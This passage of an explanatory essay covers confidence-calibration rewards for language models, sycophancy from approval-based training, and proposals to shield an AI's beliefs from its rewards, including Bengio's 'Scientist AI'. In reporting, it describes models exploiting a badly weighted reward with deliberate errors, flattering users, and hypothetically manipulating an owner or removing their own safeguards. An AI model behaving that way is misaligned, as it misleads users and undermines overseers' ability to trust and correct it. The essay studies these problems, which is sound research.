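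Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were right, which is an ordinary error-based task. This did almost as well, with a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the six other tests, but it takes two large models instead of one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for comparisons that give both approaches the same data and computing power.

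### One family of rewards

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the reward with a Brier term and the penalty t/(1 − t) belong to the same family. Suppose a model states a confidence c and a grader then applies a threshold t. If c is above t, the answer counts, earning 1 if right and −t/(1 − t) if wrong. Otherwise the model earns 0, as if it had abstained. Averaging over all thresholds with a weight of 2(1 − t) gives:

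- reward if right = the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to c = 1 − (1 − c)²
- reward if wrong = minus the integral of 2t from 0 to c = −c²

Damani and colleagues used these same rewards. This reward averages the scores of tests with different penalties, just as the Brier score averages the regret of factory owners with different repair costs.

The result also limits how heavily a reward can weight the confidence term. If the Brier term counts double, an honest attempt with a chance p of being right earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative for any p below 0.5. A deliberate error then earns more reward than an honest attempt on every question the model is more likely than not to get wrong. Damani and colleagues had tried rewards with this flaw and found no clear evidence that models exploited it. Tan and colleagues report that models do exploit it on some questions in practical datasets,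 and that rewards that meet their conditions prevent this.

### Does the added term cost right answers?

Ma and colleagues tested the reward with a Brier term on Qwen3-8B. It again improved calibration, with an average calibration error of 0.139 over the five mathematics tests, compared with 0.372 for the correctness reward. But accuracy on AIME24, a hard competition, was 32.8% instead of 40.0%, a difference of about two problems out of 30. Over all five tests, the gap was only 0.9 percentage points when both models had to state their confidence. Accuracy was also lower on all three programming tests, with the largest drop from 32.0% to 26.7%.

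Ma and colleagues blame a conflict during training between improving accuracy and reducing calibration error. Right answers tend to be the more confident ones, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, which worsens calibration in an overconfident model. This is compatible with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it. However, in their proof, Ma and colleagues treat the share of right answers as fixed when they work out how to reduce the calibration error. Getting more answers right also narrows the gap between confidence and results, so the conflict is less fundamental than they claim.

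Their remedy is to reward the words of the answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for closeness to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the question. The model got 60.8% of answers right, with a calibration error of 0.128.

The confidence reward uses absolute error, which can favour overstatement. Suppose five of eight attempts are right and the two parts of the target count equally. The target is then about 0.81 for the right attempts and 0.31 for the wrong ones. A model that can't tell right attempts from wrong ones does best by always stating 0.81, though only 62.5% are right. The good results may therefore depend on the model being able to tell the difference.

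*RL-ARC* (2026) also combines correctness with a Brier term in its reward, and uses the confidence that the model expresses both during its reasoning and in its final prediction.

### When the error measure is the reward

A model that forecasts real events doesn't need a separate reward for correctness, since it normally can't make an election or a price easier to predict by giving a bad answer. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model reads a question about a future event and gives a probability. Its reward is the negative Brier score.

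Suppose the model tries a question twice and forecasts 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.16 and −0.04, and training makes the second forecast and the reasoning that led to it more likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve how a model searches for and weighs evidence, as well as its final forecast.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes has improved Brier scores by 5 to 10%. The survey of forecasting agents adds that one model with 14 billion parameters matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

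Such scores should be compared with a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, notes that a constant forecast can score well if most events turn out the same way. If 10% of the events happen, a forecaster who always says 0.1 scores 0.09 without reading the questions.

Training for too long can also push forecasts towards 0 and 1, even though the Brier score is proper. A forecast of 0.7 may be best on average over many similar events, but each event has only one outcome, so a model trained repeatedly on the same question can score better by memorising the outcome than by estimating its probability. Developers can reduce this by stopping training early. The survey warns of a related problem, in which rewarding a model for one outcome teaches it to produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

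### Rewards for approval

Many answers can't be checked automatically, so developers reward the ones people like. People may like an answer because it agrees with them. Suppose a user states a false belief. If 40% of raters check the facts and approve only a correction, while the rest approve only agreement, correcting the user gets an average reward of 0.4 and agreeing gets 0.6. Training then favours agreement, even if the model has the information it needs to correct the mistake. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

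Human ratings are biased toward answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said it believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

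*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants also rated sycophantic answers as better, which would make the problem hard to fix with more ratings of the same kind. The 50% figure compares models with people, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training on reward. Training on human feedback can also improve accuracy, as it did when GPT-4 became much better at rejecting common misconceptions.

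### What the reward leaves out

The loss of calibration comes mainly from rewards that leave out confidence, not from reinforcement learning itself, since adding a Brier term to the reward can restore it. Some of the loss has another source, because Nakkiran and colleagues found poor calibration in pretrained models that reasoned before answering, without any reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning changes what a model's word probabilities mean, even with a well-designed reward. For the question where A has a 0.6 chance of being right, the ideal model under Damani and colleagues' reward states a confidence of 0.6 but always answers A, so its probability of writing A is 1. The stated confidence, rather than the word probabilities, now gives the chance that A is right, and it is accurate only because the reward covers it.

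A confidence term can't fix a reward for approval in the same way. If C stands for a rater's approval instead of a correct answer, the model that gets the most reward will agree with the user's false belief and state a confidence of 0.6, which is a calibrated forecast of whether the rater will approve.

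## Should an agent's beliefs be shielded from its rewards?

A shopkeeper who feels bad whenever she believes her sales are falling can feel better by improving the shop or by persuading herself that sales are fine. If the same reward shapes both her decisions and her beliefs, it reinforces whichever change brings relief sooner, often the change in belief. One remedy is to train beliefs only on prediction errors and use reward only to train the choice of actions.

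Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) that a learner may need this arrangement to learn at all. His argument has four steps:

1. To improve, a learner needs to know a direction in which a change is more likely than not to help.
2. Prediction provides one, because an error shows which way the forecast should move.
3. Action does not, because a payoff shows neither what other choices would have paid nor, if it comes late, which choice earned it.
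4. A learner must therefore borrow a direction from prediction. It learns to predict how well things will go, and then favours actions that raise the prediction.

Actor-critic systems shield their predictor, the critic, from the incentive to earn reward. A critic rewarded for high estimates would soon give every position the maximum value, and the actor could no longer tell good moves from bad ones. Demski therefore describes an "incorruptible" layer of beliefs and a layer of decisions that learns from it. He cites the bucket brigade algorithm as a warning, because some of its rules accumulated reward by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

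Demski acknowledges an exception to the third step. Policy gradient methods make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, without predicting anything. Suppose a program plays slot machines A and B equally often, and they pay 5 and 9. Each play of A shifts the program 5 units towards A, and each play of B shifts it 9 units towards B. Half of the shifts favour the worse machine, but the average shift is 2 units towards B. This works if the program meets the same situation often enough for the noise to average out, which Demski thinks would take far too long in real life. His argument therefore becomes one about speed, because an agent could learn to act without a predictor but might learn too slowly.

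He offers evolution as a counterexample to his own argument. Evolution improves creatures directly by their results, because reproductive success determines which genomes spread. But an animal can't use this signal to learn during its lifetime, since the signal works by letting some animals die. Artificial evolution doesn't avoid the problem either, because a designer has to decide which programs to copy.

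Demski has two worries about the two-layer design. First, the agent has separate goals of maximizing utility and maximizing accuracy. If it became free to redesign itself in pursuit of utility, it might remove the protection that had made it capable. Second, a sealed predictor can't take practical concerns into account. It needs to predict important things and limit its use of computing power, but letting it judge importance by reward risks the corruption that the seal was meant to prevent. Demski calls this part of his essay "intuitive/conjectural" and would prefer a unified method if anyone could find one.

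### Several training signals in one brain

Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that animal brains already use different training signals for different parts. He imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns by a single rule. After something bad happens, every connection changes in whatever way makes that event less likely to happen again. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes him less keen on camping, as intended, but also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling or to recognise a moving black shape as a spider.

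In Byrnes's reading of the neuroscience, brains keep rewards from distorting beliefs because much of their processing doesn't learn from the main reward signal. Early sensory processing learns only by prediction. Some later visual areas get a separate reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the rewards, seem to learn hardly anything, so they can't learn to reward themselves.

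Even two decisions by the same animal may need different rewards. Byrnes's example is a young bird that has to learn its song and also divide its time between practising and foraging. Suppose a foraging session is worth 0.5 and song quality runs from 0 to 1.

| Reward for a practice session | Poor singer (quality 0.2) | Good singer (quality 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the song | 0.2, so it forages | 0.9, so it practises |
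| 1 minus the quality | 0.8, so it practises | 0.1, so it forages |

If a bird is rewarded for singing well, a poor singer has little reason to practise. Rewarding bad singing gets the birds that need practice to practise, but then they earn more by singing badly. Rewarding improvement also fails if the bird learns slowly, because a gain of 0.01 per session is too small a reward to draw it away from food. Byrnes reports that evolution solved this by rewarding the part of the brain that controls the notes for good singing, and the part that decides how to spend time for practising, with a larger reward for worse singers.

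The figures apply to a bird that considers only the present session. A bird that thought further ahead could practise to improve its later songs, though Byrnes doubts that most birds can plan this way. The example shows that a single reward may not be enough, but the spider example is the better argument for shielding beliefs.

Byrnes wrote the essay in reply to *Reward Is Enough*, in which David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues at DeepMind argued that maximising reward can produce perception, language and other abilities. He thinks this is trivially true of evolution, if reproductive success counts as the reward, but mostly false of learning within a lifetime.

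Byrnes also applies the idea to a future AI system that designs solar panels and reports to its owner. If one reward trains both the designing and the reporting, and makes the system too eager for the panel to succeed, the system may choose its words to manipulate the owner into helping. Byrnes would train the choice of words on a separate reward for clear and honest communication, though he says he has no specific plan for doing so.

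This bears on Demski's worry about two masters. Byrnes says that if he could rewire his own brain, he would not make his senses serve the reward that drives his decisions, because he wants to know what is really there. An agent that understands why accurate beliefs are useful can therefore approve of shielding its beliefs from its rewards. But Byrnes expects trouble midway through training, when the planning part can already deceive or alter the other parts and does not yet have a motive to leave them alone.

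### Lions and tax letters

Scott Alexander asks in Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022) whether reinforcement learning explains why people believe what suits them. Learning from reward usefully makes someone who has been mauled by lions less likely to visit lion country. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so if the visual cortex learned from the same reward, it would stop recognising lions and the person would not escape the next one.

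Alexander concludes that reward trains the brain regions that control behaviour but not those that work out what is true. Turning one's head to look at a yellowish blob falls in between, because it is an action that produces knowledge. Most people would look, but many who suspect they are behind on their taxes avoid checking. Alexander speculates that the brain handles an unfamiliar task like taxes partly in regions that reward can train. If reward trained all of these regions, people could convince themselves that they had paid, but they could still learn not to check if it trained only 5% of them.

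In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, several readers objected that total reward does not favour failing to see a threat. Being eaten by a lion is far worse than being frightened by one, so a learner that maximises total reward has reason to see the lion. One commenter, Fox, added that the agent should compare running with not running *given that there is a lion*. An agent that isn't sure whether there is a lion should use its beliefs to make the comparison, and this works only if it updates them by Bayes' rule.

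Alexander answered with the case of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but won't sell until he retires. A green arrow pleases him and a red one upsets him, but until then no decision depends on which he sees. He never hallucinates a green arrow, even if he dies before selling and so would never have lost money by the mistake. Alexander also points out that people often eat brownies despite the long-run harm to their health, but they always see lions as lions. If long-run reward kept vision accurate, people should misperceive things about as often as they break their diets. He allows that reward might instead train vision only in broad ways, so that a change that made red arrows look green would also make many other things look wrong.

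Which side is right depends first on how long the penalty is delayed. Suppose that reading a tax letter causes 1 unit of distress and prevents a fine equivalent to 5 units, and that the reader discounts future outcomes by a factor of 0.9 per month. A fine due in 12 months counts as 5 × 0.9¹² = 1.41, which is more than the distress, so she should read the letter. A fine due in 24 months counts as only 0.40, so she gets more discounted reward by leaving the letter unopened. In the lion example, the penalty arrives within seconds, so discounting hardly reduces it.

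It also matters who a mistake harms. Suppose a bad policy would make each of a million citizens worse off by 100, and one voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. If she supports the policy by mistake, her own expected loss is 0.0001, while the expected loss to all citizens together is 100. If her friends would make her life worse by 5 for opposing the policy, her own reward strongly favours sharing their belief, whether or not it is true.

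| Case | When an error becomes costly | Who bears the cost | What the false belief brings | What reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Within seconds | The believer | No fright | Seeing the lion |
| Tax letter | After months or years | The believer | Relief | Not reading it, if she is impatient |
| Price of an asset never sold | Never | Nobody | Pleasure | Seeing a rise |
| Political opinion | After years, if ever | Mostly other people | Friends' approval | Agreeing with friends |

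The commenters are therefore right about lions, and Alexander is right that reward alone would not keep the investor's eyesight accurate. The long-run argument also shows which strategy is best, but not how anyone would learn it. A person who fails to notice a lion may not survive to correct the mistake, so evolution has to supply accurate vision in advance.

Byrnes offered a more specific explanation in the comments. A visual area called the inferotemporal cortex seems to get its own reward when something scary or exciting appears, so it is rewarded for noticing a lion. The main reward trains the regions that decide whether to open an email. This would explain why people look at lions but avoid emails, without arbitrarily assigning either task to a part of the brain.

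Another commenter, Gabriel, suggested that thoughts compete for attention according to their chance of being right multiplied by their value if right. A comforting idea with a 0.1 chance and a value of 50 scores 5, while a dull one with a 0.9 chance and a value of 5 scores 4.5, so the comforting idea wins. On this account, a person's probabilities could be accurate while she spends her time on the wrong hypotheses. Shielding her probabilities from reward would not prevent this if reward still directed her attention.

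A more familiar theory is that people deceive themselves because sincere advocates are more persuasive. Alexander replies that this explains why self-deception is useful but not how the brain does it, while learning from reward provides a mechanism that already exists. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* adds that many everyday cases aren't social, such as deciding at 10 pm that one more turn of a computer game won't hurt. The delay between the fun of playing and the next day's tiredness explains this case better than persuasion does.

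This debate consists of arguments and anecdotes. Gabriel described experiments that could test his view, in which symbols are followed by shocks or sweet drinks, but reported no results. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studies motivated reasoning that reinforcement learning induces in language models. Such reasoning is a concern for anyone who reads a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

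### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building only the protected layer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals. One part generates theories about the world, and another uses them to calculate probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues want it to help researchers, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more advanced AI safely.

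*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities someone would reach by starting from a broad prior and updating on a fixed collection of data. The paper requires a training loss that is zero only when every answer matches this posterior. The predictor can still be wrong if the data are misleading, so "honest" here means that its answers don't depend on their effects.

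The first safeguard, "contextualization", changes how the system reads its data. A program that learns to continue text will learn to repeat common claims. The Scientist AI would instead record "this source said X" as an observation and infer whether X is true. Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and the probability that its maker would advertise it as effective is 0.95 if it works and 0.90 if it doesn't. Seeing the advertisement raises the chance that the drug works only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51. If a trial had a 0.8 probability of reporting success if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't, a reported success would raise an even chance to 0.89.

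The second safeguard, "consequence invariance", requires that training never favour a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause after release. This rules out rewards for users' approval. It also rules out keeping whichever version proves most accurate in use, which seems harmless but could favour self-fulfilling predictions. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

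The predictor must still foresee the effects of its own answers, which it does by answering hypothetical questions such as "if the published forecast were 0.1, how likely would a bank run be?" Separate code then looks for a forecast that would remain true after publication. If several would, as with the newspaper that could correctly announce 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90, the 2026 safety paper allows the code to choose the safest. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain one, the newspaper would publish 0.60 and make a run six times as likely as if it had published 0.10. They say that getting accurate answers to the hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

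The third safeguard is a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% (a log-odds increase of 0.69) but release one that raised it from 50% to 60% (an increase of 0.41). A hundred answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.05 would each pass, but could together multiply the odds of harm by about 148. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers must check the combined effect separately.

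### How strong is the safety case?

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Some share of the untrained predictors with a given amount of error are dangerous. R is the largest such share for any amount of error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

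The proof is short, but it is harder to establish whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a chatbot's messages for harm to users' mental health. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to approve 100 bad messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

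They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery could make all 10,000 errors because of one bias, so the relevant probability would be the probability of that bias. The authors also say nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among those with similar amounts of error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

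LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The claim is plausible for the danger that the theorem addresses, a predictor that develops hidden goals, because deceiving people in pursuit of a goal would require inaccurate answers. It doesn't extend to misuse, since an accurate answer about a poison is more dangerous than an inaccurate one. The paper's scope excludes misuse, isolated honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on the predictor.

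Progress in 2026 was mostly theoretical. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The July safety paper sets out requirements for contextualization but does not give a finished algorithm or show that existing training methods can meet its assumptions. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components. The case for the Scientist AI therefore still rests on its design. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expresses doubt that the method would work, and argues that a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents.

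### Who chooses the questions?

No predictor can work on every question, so something has to decide which questions deserve computing time. Demski raises this worry about sealed predictors. The 2026 safety paper considers a related objection, that a competitive system must run experiments, search for information and ask its own questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or separate, audited code can make those choices. If a learned component selects which tools to use, it should be judged by whether it improves predictions, not by its effects on the world.

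The designers' values still enter training through the weight each question gets. The training loss is a weighted average over questions, and the paper requires safety questions to have at least a minimum weight. The weights would make no difference with unlimited computing power, because every answer would match the posterior, but when power is limited they determine which questions get the larger errors. Squared error had a similar effect when it made the learner with little memory store the useless quantity.

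Values can influence which questions a predictor studies without biasing its answers. Suppose the evidence gives a 0.2 chance that a lion is near. Multiplying the whole loss for this question by 100 makes the predictor work harder on it, but its best answer is still 0.2. Doubling the loss only when there is a lion changes the best answer to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.33. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same distinction. In their account, a classifier trained on the log score has no preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does. The safety paper likewise requires that the weight on a question not depend on which outcomes people prefer.

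This largely answers Demski's worry, but a biased choice of questions can still mislead the agent. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a design in which a free "generator" proposes hypotheses and directs attention, while a neutral "estimator" judges how probable the hypotheses are. They say that the generator can safely produce self-serving arguments because the estimator will evaluate them. That works for arguments the generator produces, but the estimator can't correct for a hypothesis that the generator never raises. Similarly, someone who never opens letters from the tax office may not learn that she owes tax, even if she accurately judges every letter she reads.

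### Turning predictions into actions

A user can also build an agent out of an honest predictor. She lists ten possible actions, asks the predictor how likely each is to get her what she wants, takes the one with the highest probability, reports the result and asks again. The user and predictor together have a goal, even though the predictor alone has none. A program can run the same loop in her place.

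Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent, but argue that the goals would then at least be explicit in code that people can inspect, not hidden in a trained network. The guardrail could also veto harmful actions. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and let the public ask only about facts, not about how agents would behave. A user who couldn't ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug could still ask which product results from heating certain chemicals. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from a second copy of the system that filters dangerous questions.

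### Three designs compared

A designer can keep beliefs and rewards fully separate, train one shared model on both signals, or train everything on a single objective.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full separation | Reward can't change the answers, even when errors cost the agent nothing | Someone else must choose the questions, and the predictor may learn much that nobody needs |
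| Shared model, two signals | Forecasts still have to match outcomes, and reward helps the model learn what is useful | The two signals compete for the model's capacity, and reward may leak into beliefs |
| Single objective | Every part works towards the same goal | Beliefs stay accurate only where errors reduce the reward |

In the shared design, the effect of reward on beliefs depends on where the two signals meet. If forecasts learn only from errors and actions only from reward, the best forecast is still the true probability, though the model may lack the capacity to calculate it. If both signals act on the same belief, the result is a compromise between accuracy and comfort. Suppose the true chance of bad news is p* and the agent minimizes the squared error of its belief p plus a discomfort of λp. The total, (p − p*)² + λp, is lowest at p = p* − λ/2. With p* = 0.2, a λ of 0.1 lowers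 the belief to 0.15, and a λ of 0.4 lowers it to 0. When the evidence is overwhelming and p* is 1, a λ of 0.4 still leaves a belief of 0.8. A partly shielded agent would admit obvious bad news but miss the early signs of it, much like Alexander's taxpayers.

A single objective can be enough for a chess program, because errors in its evaluations lose games and it can play millions of games. A single objective is riskier for an adviser whose clients reward pleasant forecasts and discover the errors years later, if at all. Fully shielding beliefs from rewards is most useful in the adviser's case, provided that someone else decides which questions she has to answer.
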